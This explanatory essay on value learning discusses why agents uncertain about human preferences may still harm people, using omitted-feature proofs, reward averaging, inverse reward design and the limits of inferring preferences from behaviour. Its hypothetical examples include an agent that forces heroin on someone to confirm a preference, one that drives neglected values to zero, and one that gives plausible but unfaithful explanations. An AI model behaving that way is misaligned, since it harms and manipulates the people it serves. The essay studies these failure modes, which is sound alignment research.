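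*The Artificial Intentional Stance* explains how an agent could go wrong in this way. An agent in an assistance game assumes that the behaviour it observes comes from another agent. That behaviour actually depends on the whole universe, and the part that the agent treats as its partner may not be a human. Suppose a family buys whatever a supermarket's app recommends. The agent might predict their shopping very well by treating the family and the app as a single partner. It would then conclude that its partner wants to spend more at the supermarket.

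The reply in the comments was that a reward function built on the wrong concepts counts as an incorrect belief about the reward function. This keeps Shah's claim true, since it only concerns agents whose belief is correct. The commenter was still uneasy about calling a model "wrong" when it makes the same predictions as the right one, because people might think that a reasonable-sounding universal prior and plenty of data would remove the error.

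The commenter is right that data can't distinguish between two models that give every observation the same probability. Each observation multiplies the probability of both models by the same number, so a strange model that starts out four times as probable as the right one will still be four times as probable after a million observations. A universal prior favors shorter programs, and the strange model could be the shorter one. So if "correct" includes having the right concepts, predicting people well isn't enough to show that an agent's belief is correct.

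*The Artificial Intentional Stance* argues that a designer can't solve this by letting the agent find its own best model of the world and then adding a rule that says which object is the person. Its example is a person who wants to eat a strawberry. The person's idea of eating, and even of a strawberry, depends on what people can do and want to do, so the agent needs to understand the whole scene in human terms. The essay also argues that training the agent to predict better probably won't produce this understanding, because the human way of seeing things doesn't give the best predictions. The agent needs information from people about how they understand themselves.

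In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth argues that people care about things they infer from what they see and hear, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. They want these things to actually be a certain way, not just look that way. But some of the things people care about may not exist. If someone wants ghosts to be happy, an agent with a more accurate model of the world won't find any ghosts to help. The agent can adopt the person's model and share its mistakes, or use a better one in which some of the person's values have no clear meaning. Wentworth thinks the main conceptual barrier to alignment is finding what human concepts refer to, if anything.

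An agent can also mistake which real thing people care about. In one of Wentworth's examples, an AI shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. People rank worlds low when they see news pictures of mass graves, but they don't notice a genocide that the pictures leave out. The AI may conclude that people want genocides to stay out of the news.

Wentworth does think that some human concepts carry over to other models. Trees follow a pattern that recurs all over the world, and looking at one helps in predicting others, so even an alien would have reason to notice them. The concept of death seems much closer to that of a tree than to that of a ghost. A person who dies stops talking, moving and fetching rice, and an agent that predicts people well has to account for that, so it probably has a concept close to "killed". This answers part of the commenter's objection,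 but the designer still has to connect that concept to the reward function. That is easier with systems like GOOD, whose goals are already in human language, though such a system may still apply a word like "safe" to things that people wouldn't call safe.

### Whether there is a true reward function

All of this assumes that people have a true reward function for the agent to find. Austin Spizzirri disputes that in the April 2026 revision of *The Specification Trap*, drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that basic values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. A reward function gives every outcome a number, so it ranks any two outcomes as equally good or one as better. If Berlin is right, some outcomes can't be compared like this, and the true reward function doesn't exist. Adding more reward functions to the prior wouldn't help, since they would all have the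 same problem.

One response is to keep several scores for each outcome. Suppose a woman has to choose between a job abroad and caring for her father at home. Taking the job scores 9 for career and 2 for family, and staying scores 2 and 9. Turning down the job and also leaving her father alone scores 1 and 1. An agent can reject that last option without deciding how much each score matters, because it is worse than the other two on both scores. But the agent can't determine from the scores alone whether she should take the job. Spizzirri accepts that several scores represent such conflicts better than one does, but objects that the agent still has to act, so it must weigh the scores implicitly, choose arbitrarily, or ask a person every time.

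Spizzirri also considers having people tell the agent how to resolve conflicts between values, but people disagree about that too. A designer could specify a procedure for working out what people value, much as Armstrong proposed, but different procedures give different answers. Spizzirri finds retraining the agent on new preferences more promising, but the agent still pursues a fixed target between updates. AI can also change what people's words mean. For example, a system trained to be "transparent" may learn to give clear explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answers. The original training standard doesn't distinguish these from honest explanations, because nobody needed that distinction when writing it.

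Philosophers still dispute Berlin's view, and Spizzirri doesn't claim to have proved that every fixed specification must fail. Even if Berlin is right, much of Shah's argument still holds. People can have clear preferences about some things without being able to rank everything, as the woman's worst option shows. However their values conflict, nearly everyone would reject a future in which an AI kills them, and an agent could know this without a complete reward function. The next step, where the agent maximises a single score, is harder to defend. If that score gives liberty even slightly too much weight relative to equality, a powerful agent might sacrifice a great deal of equality for liberty, a trade people never agreed to.

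### The cost of learning every value

Even if every value could be expressed as a number, agreeing on all of them might take too much communication. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) models alignment as a conversation among N agents, who may be people or machines. They can start with different priors, and they exchange messages until they probably agree closely on each of M objectives. Nayebi first assumes the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power, to show that the difficulty doesn't come from human or machine limitations.

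In the worst case, the number of bits the agents must exchange is still at least proportional to M × N² × log(1/ε), where M is the number of objectives, N is the number of agents, and ε is how far apart their final estimates may be. Doubling the number of objectives doubles this minimum, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. Nayebi regards the number of objectives as the more basic obstacle in practice, because the machines don't usually need to agree with each other as long as they agree with people, which reduces N² to N.

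The resources needed to reach agreement can also depend on D, the number of states of the world that might matter. Under some further assumptions about how the agents communicate, the minimum is roughly proportional to M × N² × D. D can be enormous, since thirty yes-or-no facts about a household allow more than a billion combinations. For agents with limited computing power that learn by sampling situations, the resources needed can grow exponentially with D if the agents have to agree about rare events. In one of Nayebi's examples, they exceed the number of atoms in the observable universe.

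Shah was describing an agent that already has a correct belief, so these results don't contradict Shah's claim. They concern the worst case, and agents that already agree don't need to exchange any messages. But the results suggest that giving an agent a correct belief about everything people value could require an extremely large amount of communication. A language model can get much of the information from text that people have already written. Nayebi argues that the minimum amount of communication includes this information too, but it is much easier to collect than answers to billions of new questions.

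Nayebi recommends choosing a small set of values for each use of AI. A coding agent, for example, mainly needs to write complete, working and well-documented code, and doesn't have to resolve every moral question. Nayebi proposes people's ability to correct the agent as one small target that almost everyone could accept, and recommends concentrating tests on the situations where mistakes would be most dangerous.

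## Building in background facts, such as that people do not want to be killed

Shah's argument requires only that the agent know certain general truths before it does anything drastic, not that it know everything people value. Shah's two examples, about being killed and being happy, concern what people want or want to avoid.

The argument also needs facts about how much better or worse things get as people have more or less of something. Each additional amount of a good usually matters less than the last. A hungry person values the first bowl of soup more than the second, and may not want a tenth. Some goods are also essential, so losing any one of them is very bad however plentiful the others are. In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong (2019) gives the example of a universe with twice as much friendship and no fun, which nobody would consider as good as an ideal one. He adds that a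 universe without people, or beings like them, is a failure and not just the zero point of a scale.

An agent can be very uncertain about human preferences and still lack background facts, such as that people do not want to be killed. For example, the machine in Astral Codex Ten that was unsure only about people's favourite colour of paperclip could ask about colours for years without finding any reason to keep people alive.

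### Why one sentence is not enough

Suppose a designer gives the sentence "people do not want to be killed" to an agent that runs a hospital. One disease kills 30 patients in 100, and an operation cures it but kills 1 in 100. If the agent treats the sentence as a ban on any action that might kill someone, it will refuse to operate, and 29 more patients in every 100 will die. If it treats the sentence as an order to minimise deaths, it may operate but then never discharge anyone, because traffic is more dangerous than a hospital bed.

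An agent told that people do not want to be killed also needs to know whether "killed" includes letting someone die or exposing them to a small risk. It needs to know the exceptions, such as a dying patient who refuses further treatment. It also needs to know how to weigh avoiding death against other goods, since people accept a slight risk of death to drive to a concert but would not accept a large one. "People want to be happy" is similarly incomplete. A commenter on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* imagined an agent that believed people want only endorphins, chemicals the brain releases, and so might fill the universe with rats on happy drugs.

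*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares the designer of an AI to someone drafting a contract, since both have to turn what they intend into terms that can guide another party's behaviour. Contracts routinely leave things out, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, list some of the reasons, including simple mistakes and the effort of thinking through every case.

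### When every candidate leaves something out

A value learner maximises the average of its candidate objectives, so it ignores anything that none of them includes, as the kitchen robot could ignore poison. Results about machines with one incomplete objective therefore also apply to value learners.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the world as a list of features that people care about, each with a lowest possible value. People want more of every feature, but limited resources force trade-offs. The machine's objective increases with some of the features and ignores the rest. The paper proves that if the machine settles on a final state, every ignored feature is at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a feature in its objective. That would raise its score, so the machine would not have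 settled on that state.

Their example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the system's objective includes only the first two. The total value is the sum of the four features, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose each feature starts at 4.5, for a total of 18, and none can fall below zero. The system first uses up the spare capacity, which raises revenue and engagement to about 5.5 each and the total to 19.9. After that, it can raise its score only by taking resources from diversity and well-being. It ends with revenue and engagement at 7.1 each, the other two at zero, and a total of 14.1. Because the total rises at first, designers who checked only the early results would think the system was working.

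Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the harm can be arbitrarily large under two conditions. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must eventually lead to a state that is either impossible or very bad. Second, at least one ignored feature must be able to fall far enough.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth objects that this result doesn't show that real harm will occur. In his example, people care about happiness and beauty, but a machine maximises only happiness. If both start at 2, for a total of 4, the machine ends with happiness at about 4.25 and beauty at zero. People are slightly better off, because beauty couldn't fall below zero. If both start at 3, the same final state leaves them worse off. Neth also objects that the first condition excludes any measure of value with a lower limit, although a bad objective can clearly do harm even when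 such a limit exists.

Neth proposes a different condition, called Actual Balance. It holds when some feature that the machine's objective ignores is above its minimum today, and every possible state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the present. If the condition holds, a machine that fully optimises its objective must leave people worse off than they are now. Human survival seems to meet the condition easily, since billions of people are alive and nearly everyone would prefer the present to any future in which nobody is. So we don't have to treat extinction as infinitely bad to conclude that an agent whose candidates all ignore survival is dangerous.

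The conclusion concerns only the state the agent eventually reaches, and Neth notes that it does not establish how soon the harm begins. An agent with too little control over the world might never reach that state. The proof also assumes that every ignored feature uses resources the agent could spend on something else. As long as an agent needs people to run its power stations, killing them would lower its score, so it would have a reason to keep them alive even though no candidate includes survival. That protection would end once machines could do the work with fewer resources.

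### When only some candidates include it

More likely, some of the agent's hypotheses about human preferences will include people's survival and others will overlook it. Suppose the agent has 10 units of resources to divide between output, x, and protecting people, s. It gives probability 0.9 to a hypothesis on which only output matters, so the reward is x. It gives the other 0.1 to a hypothesis on which the reward is x minus a loss, L, that people suffer if s is below 1.

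Spending more than 1 unit on protection gains nothing, and neither does spending a fraction of a unit. The agent therefore has two plans to compare:

- With no protection, the expected reward is 10 − 0.1 × L.
- With 1 unit of protection, it is 9.

The agent protects people only if L is greater than 10. Suppose the second hypothesis is true. If L is 5, the agent leaves people unprotected, and the true reward is 5 when it could have been 9. If L is instead 1,000, the agent protects them and the true reward is 9, the highest possible, even though the agent thinks the second hypothesis is only 10% likely.

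Suppose the designer adds the loss to both hypotheses. Leaving people unprotected is then worth 10 − L, so the agent protects them whenever L is greater than 1. Building in this background fact lowers the threshold from 10 to 1, because the agent no longer discounts the loss for the chance that it isn't real.

This example helps to settle a disagreement between Demski and Armstrong. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski argued that the true reward function is guaranteed to influence the agent's choice only if its weight is more than one half. The weights determine how much the agent will give up under one candidate reward function to gain under another, but they don't reserve a share of the resources for each. If a plan is good enough under all the other candidates, the agent may choose it even though it is the worst plan under the true one. Armstrong replied that this is correct only if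 the true reward is roughly proportional to resources. If people lose a great deal when some key variable falls too low, the agent will usually avoid that loss even when the true candidate has little weight.

Demski's argument fits the case where L is 5, and Armstrong's fits the case where L is 1,000. If the second hypothesis has probability p and skipping protection gains G units of output, the agent protects people when L is greater than G/p. Armstrong is right that a large L can make up for a small p, but a large G can offset the large L. If p is 0.1 and a powerful agent finds a way to turn the last unit of resources into 1,000 units of output, L has to be greater than 10,000 for the agent to protect people.

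Diminishing returns limit G. Suppose that under both hypotheses the reward from output is the square root of the number of units. The tenth unit then adds 0.16 to the reward, and the agent protects people once L is above 1.6. If the agent has 10,000 units, the last one adds 0.005, and L only has to be above 0.05. Under the original hypotheses, the threshold stays at 10 however many units the agent has. So the designer needs to build in both a steep loss where people are harmed and diminishing returns to everything the agent might gain by harming them.

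Demski agreed that some further assumption was necessary, but he wasn't sure it should be about resources. He was more interested in how the agent gets its candidate reward functions. They all have to fit the same evidence about people, so they probably agree about a lot, which makes it harder to satisfy most of them while failing one completely. He didn't think this was quite enough. Armstrong explained that by "resources" he meant that the best reward function behaves like a softened minimum of several features. If friendship and fun score 9 and safety scores 1, the overall score is close to 1. An agent that doesn't know which features belong in the minimum can include them all with different weights.

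A commenter suggested that the true preferences needn't be among the candidates, as long as some candidate rules out every plan that the true preferences would rule out. The ten-unit example partly supports this, because a candidate that is wrong about output but right about L protects people as well as the true one would. However, it can only stop a plan if its probability times the loss is large enough. Demski pointed out that the agent may well have candidates that rate a terrible plan very low, but "they just happen to be out-voted."

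The agent can also do better if it can still learn. Suppose L is 8, so leaving people unprotected has an expected reward of 9.2. A reliable answer about which hypothesis is true would raise the agent's expected reward to 9.9, so it would give up as much as 0.7 to get one. Demski replied to this kind of point that the value of information is always finite, so the agent may still sacrifice a plausible candidate.

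### When such a sacrifice is reasonable

Later in 2019, Armstrong asked when it is a mistake to sacrifice the less likely candidate. He described a robot that can't learn which of two rewards is correct. It assigns a 50.1% probability to a reward for each turn it spends in a square on the left, and 49.9% to a reward for each turn in a square on the right. The best policy is to go left and stay there forever. Armstrong defends this as fair, even with the probabilities so close. He argues that someone who cared only about the right-hand square would have agreed to the policy before knowing which candidate would be more likely. Going back and forth would waste turns in the middle.

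A square may also give reward under both candidates. Armstrong adds one that gives 0.7 per turn under the first candidate and 0.5 under the second. Its expected reward is 0.60, compared with 0.50 for the left-hand square, so the robot settles on this compromise. But if a square gives 1.5 under the first candidate and minus 0.1 under the second, its expected reward is 0.70, so the robot goes there and does active harm if the second candidate is true.

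Slightly diminishing returns also change the robot's behaviour. Armstrong supposes that after n turns in a square, the next turn there is worth 1/(log n + 1). The robot then keeps returning to both squares forever, as long as it gives neither a probability of zero. But it can take a long time to reach the less likely one. A robot 90% sure of the left would spend about 3,000 turns there before the right looked better, even if moving between them took no time. That delay is acceptable for a good that can wait, but protecting people's lives requires a steep loss as well.

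Armstrong concludes that designers needn't worry unduly about this kind of failure if four conditions hold. The agent must average its candidate reward functions rather than use only the most likely one. An ideal reward function must be among the candidates, without any unusual penalty to its probability. The candidates must use comparable scales. If the ideal reward has diminishing returns, the agent must take this into account. He thinks the second condition is the hardest to ensure, because designers often give simpler candidates more weight, and a reward function that includes everything people need is unlikely to be simple. If the hypothesis that includes protection had only a millionth of the weight, as salad did under the universal prior, L would have to exceed about a million before the agent protected anyone.

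Shah commented that Armstrong's analysis applies only when the agent can't learn about the true reward. If it can, maximising the current average is almost always worse than finding out more.

### Writing the facts by hand

The most direct way to supply background facts is to write them down, but *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (Armstrong, 2019) shows how this can fail. In its example, a robot has to cross a grid to reach a flag and loses 1 point per turn. Its designer adds a penalty of 100 points for running over a baby, and the robot goes around the baby but smashes some vases. The designer can add a penalty for vases too, but will discover the next omission only when the robot destroys something else.

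Armstrong suggests that the robot should treat the instruction as information about what else might matter, with the baby as one example of the things people don't want it to crush. Suppose the robot has learned from other examples that people value about one in six kinds of object, at about 10 points each. It now faces six unfamiliar kinds of object. Its best route takes 9 turns and crosses two of them, for an expected score of −9 − 10 × 2/6, or about −12.3.

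The robot can also learn how wrong its designers tend to be. In Armstrong's example, people value one object in three. The designers first estimate one in twelve, then correct this to one in nine and finally to one in six. If the robot notices that each correction raises the estimate, it can infer that the real figure is one in three and choose a route that risks only one object.

The researcher Wei Dai asked how the AI would work out that its designers were wrong about something if they had expressed no doubt about it. For example, they might have given zero value to a kind of computation that was actually very bad. Armstrong answered that this part of the proposal was more of an aspiration. That leaves a serious gap, since designers are most likely to express no doubt about things that never occurred to them.

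*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) formalizes a similar idea. It treats the reward function a designer writes as evidence about the true one, and infers a probability distribution over what the true one might be. Suppose the designer tested the function only on dirt and grass, and the robot later comes across lava. The function has no penalty for lava, so a robot that takes it literally drives in and destroys itself. But any penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour in the tests, so its absence is not evidence that lava is safe.

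A robot that reasons like this is rightly unsure whether lava is bad. As Shah noted, it avoids the lava only because its designers also made it cautious about the unknown, and it would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold for the same reason. The method stops the robot from drawing a false conclusion, but the background fact that lava is bad has to come from somewhere else.

### Inferring them from the state of the world

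People have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves, so an agent can learn about their preferences from the current state of the world. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that simulates what a person would have done before the robot arrived under different possible reward functions, and favours the reward functions that make the present state likely.

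Suppose a vase stands in a busy hallway, where someone who didn't care about it would knock it over one day in ten. If the person doesn't care, the chance that the vase survives 50 days is 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a percent. Someone who cared would almost certainly have left it intact. A robot that finds the vase unbroken after 50 days should therefore multiply the odds that the person cares about it by nearly 200. If the vase stood in a corner where nobody walks, it would have survived either way, so the robot would learn nothing about whether the person cares.

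Shah and colleagues tested the method in small simulated worlds where a person called Alice had been acting before the robot arrived. They compared a robot using the method with one that only followed its instructions and two that also tried to limit their effects on the world. One of these two was penalised for any change, and the other for making states of the world harder to reach.

In the first test, Alice told the robot to go to a door and forgot to mention a vase on the way. The robot that only followed instructions broke the vase, and the others went around it. The second test added a toy train running along a track. The robot that penalised change broke the train immediately so that it would stay in one place. The robot using the new method, which inferred Alice's preferences, left the train alone because its position was not evidence of what Alice wanted. In the third test, the robot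 had no instructions, but it could see two apples in an initially empty basket. Only the robot using the new method inferred that Alice wanted apples and began to pick them.

The fourth test involved a side effect that Alice wanted. The train would stop without a new battery, and one of the two batteries was already gone. When the instructions mentioned only the door, the two robots that limited their effects left the remaining battery alone, so the train stopped. The robot using the new method inferred that Alice wanted the train to keep running and delivered the battery.

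The new method failed the fifth test, where the vase was far from any path Alice would have taken. The fact that the vase was intact was therefore no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot walked over it. When the researchers stopped telling the robot where Alice had started, it avoided the vase because it considered routes on which she might have broken it.

The results also depended on how long the robot assumed Alice had been acting. It learned little if it assumed too short a time. If it assumed too long a time, it still learned what not to break but underestimated what she wanted done, because picking only two apples in 100 steps would suggest that she didn't care much about apples.

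These first experiments gave the robot an exact model of how its world worked and a list of hand-picked features. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced the list with learned features and trained models to simulate a person's actions backwards in time. In simulations of robot movement, the method could reproduce a specific skill after seeing a single state from someone performing it. This is a considerable advance on the earlier grid experiments, but it is still far from inferring what a whole society wants.

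An agent that looked at the real world in this way would find plenty of evidence that people don't want to die, such as railings, door locks and hospitals. It would find less evidence that they want to avoid extinction, because for most of history nobody was able to kill everyone. Humanity's survival, like that of the vase in the corner, is therefore weak evidence of what people want. Shah and colleagues similarly point out that people need oxygen in the atmosphere, but the method wouldn't infer that they want it because they didn't put it there. The researchers thought this mattered little for household robots but might matter for more capable systems. An agent powerful enough to change the atmosphere would need to get the fact that people want oxygen another way.

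### Taking them from what people write

Text fills many of these gaps. People have written that they need oxygen and that they don't want humanity to die out, even though neither is easy to infer from the state of the world. They have also written at length about the scope, exceptions and weight of the rule against killing. Laws define self-defence, medical guidelines explain when a patient may refuse treatment, and safety regulations weigh small risks of death against cost. A language model trained on this material can explain why the hospital should operate and then send its patients home. Some alignment researchers argued in 2023 that GPT-4 could already distinguish good outcomes from bad ones about as well as people could.

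Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI systems from human feedback, thinks that realistic uncertainty about what people want is very unlikely to produce an AI that murders everyone, because people so obviously oppose this. His remark supports the claim in Shah's argument that most needs support, which is that a competent learner would know this fact in time. It also makes uncertainty about preferences less useful as a safety measure, because if an AI did kill everyone, the cause would probably not be doubt about whether people objected. Christiano still thinks the wider problem of inferring what people want is very hard, and he doesn't think that uncertainty avoids it.

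He seems right about murder. But an agent built on a language model has to do more than state that people don't want to be killed. Its designers have to make sure that every reward function with any real weight counts killing people as a loss, and testing whether they have succeeded is a separate task. Text is also less helpful about trade-offs that people haven't faced. Suppose an agent could cure most diseases with a technology that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone. People have written arguments on both sides of such questions, but they haven't agreed on how large a loss everyone's death would be.

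Suppose the designer in the ten-unit example includes the loss in every candidate and sets L at 1,000, but all the candidates assume that 1 unit of protection is enough when people actually need 2. The agent uses exactly 1 unit for protection, and people suffer the whole loss. If it had assigned even a 1% probability to people needing 2, it would have used a second unit, because a 1% chance of losing 1,000 is an expected loss of 10, and using that unit for output instead would gain only 1.

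## Linking what people do to what they want

Even if the designer gives every candidate the right losses, the agent still needs evidence to choose between the candidates, and it interprets that evidence using its observation model. The kitchen robot with the swapped figures for rice had a wrong model by mistake, and Shah acknowledged that such errors could cause the same trouble as a wrong prior. A harder problem is that the model chosen on purpose by researchers is also wrong, because people systematically depart from it.

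### The usual model and one update

The usual model assumes that people mostly choose what is better for them and sometimes slip, with bad slips much rarer than small ones. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, use a version of it that comes to this when each option has a definite reward:

P(c | θ) = exp(β × R(c, θ)) / Σ exp(β × R(c′, θ))

Here c is the option the person picks, θ is the true reward function, and the sum runs over every option c′ the person could have picked. The number β measures how reliably the person chooses well. If β is zero, they choose at random, and if it is very large, they almost always take the best option. Researchers call a person who chooses this way noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational.

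Suppose someone chooses between fruit and cake. One candidate reward function gives fruit 1 point and cake 0, and the other does the reverse. With β equal to 2, a person takes the option they prefer with probability e² / (e² + 1), or 88%, and the other with probability 12%. The robot starts at even odds and sees the person take cake. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds in favour of cake by the ratio of these probabilities, about 7.4, so the robot assigns 88% probability to the person preferring cake.

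Now suppose the person really prefers fruit but gives in to whatever is in sight. The cake is on the counter and the fruit is in the fridge, so the cake gains 2 points of appeal at the moment of choosing, and the person takes it 88% of the time. After seeing the person choose cake on nine evenings and fruit on one, the robot puts the odds that the person prefers cake at about 9 million to 1.

A correct prior over preferences doesn't prevent this error. If 99 homes in 100 prefer fruit and the robot starts with exactly that figure, it still ends up with odds of about 90,000 to 1 for cake. The guarantee for an exact prior doesn't apply because the robot's observation model is wrong, and more evidence makes its belief worse.

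A robot that knew about the temptation would draw the opposite conclusion from the same ten evenings. It would treat each choice of cake as weak evidence, since nearly everyone takes cake that is in front of them, and the one choice of fruit as strong evidence, since a cake-lover would pass up the cake only about once in 400 evenings. Starting from even odds, the robot would be 94% sure that the person prefers fruit.

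The same error can lead an agent to discard background facts. Suppose fastening a seat belt takes three seconds and lowers the chance of dying on a trip by 1 in 10 million. A perfectly rational driver who doesn't fasten it must value the rest of their life at less than 30 million seconds of their time, about a year. An agent that treated thousands of such choices as perfectly rational could come to believe that people hardly mind dying, even if its prior favored the opposite view. The designer could prevent this by giving that belief zero probability, but Russell advises never giving any hypothesis zero probability.

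In the discussion under *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016), Armstrong gave a starker example, in which someone threatens a person with a gun and orders them to say they are perfectly happy. A sensible model implies that the person is lying, but a model that assumes people are always rational implies that they really like being threatened.

Armstrong feared that an agent with a bad model might manipulate people into confirming that they wanted whatever was easiest to provide, for example by forcing heroin on someone who would then ask for more. A commenter replied with an example in which the agent thinks there is a 40% chance that the person likes heroin, which would be worth 5 points to them, and a 60% chance that it would be worth minus 5. The agent also assumes that people report their tastes correctly 80% of the time, whether or not they have been drugged. Giving the drug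 is then worth minus 1 in expectation, and the agent expects to learn just as much by asking first, so it has no reason to give it.

That answers the worry about manipulation in this case, but the observation model is still wrong. If someone else drugs the person and they then ask for heroin, the agent's probability that they like it rises to 73%. Giving them more heroin then has an expected value of about 2.3 points, so the agent supplies it. Armstrong was still worried about manipulation, too. He said that an agent that could foresee the drug's effect could still treat the person as rational by supposing that they like heroin in exactly the worlds where someone forces it on them.

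### Three readings of the same behaviour

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that even a clever agent can't work out both people's biases and their preferences from behaviour alone.

Armstrong and Mindermann split a person into a reward function, R, and a *planner*, p, which stands for everything that turns a reward function into behaviour, including skill, habits and biases. Together these produce a *policy*, π, a complete account of what the person does in every situation. They assume the agent knows the whole policy in advance, so it has nothing left to learn by watching. Its task is to find the right pair of planner and reward function among all those for which p(R) = π.

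Every reward function R can be paired with some planner to produce the observed behaviour π. Let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π, so the behaviour doesn't rule out R, however much of it the agent has seen.

Consider someone who always takes the cake. Armstrong and Mindermann's construction gives three readings:

- The person is perfectly rational and gets 1 point for doing exactly what they do in each situation, and nothing for doing anything else.
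- The person is perfectly anti-rational. They lose 1 point for doing what they do, and their planner always picks the worst option.
- The person has no preferences. Every outcome is worth zero, and the planner produces the behaviour regardless.

A fourth reading is that the person would prefer fruit but gives in to temptation. All four predict the same behaviour on every future evening, so watching the person longer cannot change the readings' relative odds. This problem differs from a missing hypothesis because the true reading may well be on the agent's list.

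Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity, which scientists often use to choose between theories that fit the data equally well, doesn't help here. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Running p on R produces π, so a program that describes a fitting pair already contains a description of the behaviour, and it can't be much shorter than the shortest such description. Each of the three readings consists of that shortest description and a few extra instructions, so all three are close to the minimum length.

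The sensible reading has to specify how strong the temptation is, when it operates and which choices count as giving in. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account of human preferences would have to specify how much of each price was bias and explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. If the sensible reading takes 100 more bits to describe than the rational one, a simplicity prior makes it about 10³⁰ times less likely.

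They argue that the sensible reading is longer, but they state this as a conjecture and don't prove it. It is hard to see how anyone could prove it without first defining "sensible". They point out that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and that people change their minds about which choices are rational when someone argues with them. This suggests that a judgement about irrationality depends on the judge as well as on the behaviour.

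They do prove a result that bears more directly on Shah's reply. If a planner and a reward function together fit the behaviour, reversing both gives another pair that fits equally well and is about equally simple in any reasonable programming language. The reversed planner pursues the opposite of whatever reward function it receives, so the two reversals cancel. Behaviour that fits people who want to stay alive and mostly manage it therefore fits equally well people who want to die and are very bad at it. One explanation may be a few bits simpler than the other, and a ten-bit difference would favour it by about a thousand to one, but the choice of language could determine which one is simpler.

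A prior over preferences can break this tie. If the designer has made it nearly certain that people don't want to die, the twin starts with almost no probability, and behaviour that fits both readings equally can't raise it. In this respect building in background facts does exactly what it should. It doesn't tell the agent how to learn the rest, though. To update on behaviour, the agent needs the probability of that behaviour under each reward function:

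P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

The sum over planners can't be computed without P(p), the probability of each planner. If P(p) puts all its weight on the planner that ignores preferences, the agent will learn nothing about preferences from behavior, and its posterior will equal its prior. The agent therefore needs a prior over planners as well as a correct prior over human preferences.

### Why unlimited data does not help

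Christiano had already reached a similar conclusion, as Armstrong acknowledged in the 2016 discussion. Christiano described an "easy" version of the problem, in which the machine has unlimited computing power and a table listing what a person would do after any possible series of observations. The task is to find any reasonable account of what that person wants, even an approximate one. He thought this version was still wide open, and very hard even if the person was making simple decisions in a toy universe.

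Christiano argued that a robot can't improve on a person's choices just by predicting them accurately, even though better prediction makes a better model in most of machine learning. A perfect model of the cake-eater predicts cake on nearly nine evenings in ten, and a robot that acts on it will serve cake just as often. To do better than the person, the robot has to know which choices were mistakes, and nothing in the table labels them. Christiano therefore called the model of human error "the main affair", and he expected that describing how people fall short of rationality would be about as hard as describing human behaviour completely.

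He didn't think a principled theory of the brain would necessarily save the project. A scientist might reasonably say that the human brain is optimising reproductive success, which isn't what anyone wants a machine to maximise for them.

Christiano allowed that the problem is manageable where people behave almost rationally and a simple model of their errors is nearly right, as when they drive from one place to another. He doubted that the same would hold for designing a city or running a company. Errors in inferring preferences may not matter much for machines with limited power. A commenter on *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* observed that a household robot needn't find the optimal cleaning schedule, as long as it cleans fairly regularly. That offers little reassurance about an agent powerful enough to reshape a city, because a small misreading of what people want could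 then have large effects.

### Assumptions that would settle it

People work out each other's preferences every day. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they can do this because they share *normative assumptions*, which they didn't get from observation. These are assumptions about which preferences are likely, or about what counts as behaving more or less rationally. Armstrong and Mindermann connect this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is.

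The assumption can be simple. Suppose a researcher puts the cake and the fruit side by side on the counter. Temptation now affects both equally, and the person takes fruit 88% of the time. The person may prefer fruit and give in to what is in sight, or may really prefer to eat whatever is in sight, and prefer fruit when both are. If the designer assumes that people don't care where their food was standing, only the first reading remains. Both the experiment and the assumption are needed to decide between the two.

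Researchers have proposed several ways to link what people do to what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Owain Evans and colleagues, who assume that people have particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and infer the strength of the bias and the preferences together. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves suggest using the fact that people often agree about who is being irrational. *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* uses the term "bridging assumptions" for the rules that tell an agent how to update when, for example, someone orders Sichuan hot pot in a restaurant. In the 2016 discussion, Christiano preferred to specify directly how observations depend on preferences that were fixed before the agent acted. He agreed that such a model is very difficult to write, but noted that the researchers working on the problem believe they can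 make one that is good enough.

Shah tried to have the machine learn people's biases. On the podcast AXRP (2020) he gave the example of hyperbolic discounting, in which people discount the future more heavily than any rational account would allow. His approach had to start from either the assumption that people are nearly rational or a set of tasks in which the person's goal is already known. If a shopper is known to want the cheapest soap, the machine can learn how often packaging misleads them and allow for this when they buy peanuts. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reports that Shah and his co-authors concluded that learning biases without prior knowledge is difficult.

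Hong and colleagues cite a result that a machine can infer preferences more accurately from an irrational person than from a perfect expert, if it knows the type of irrationality. The exponential model shows how this could happen. A perfectly rational person always takes fruit, whether they prefer it by a tenth of a point or by ten points, so their choices don't reveal the strength of the preference. But if β is 1 and a noisy person takes fruit 73% of the time, they must prefer it by about 1 point.

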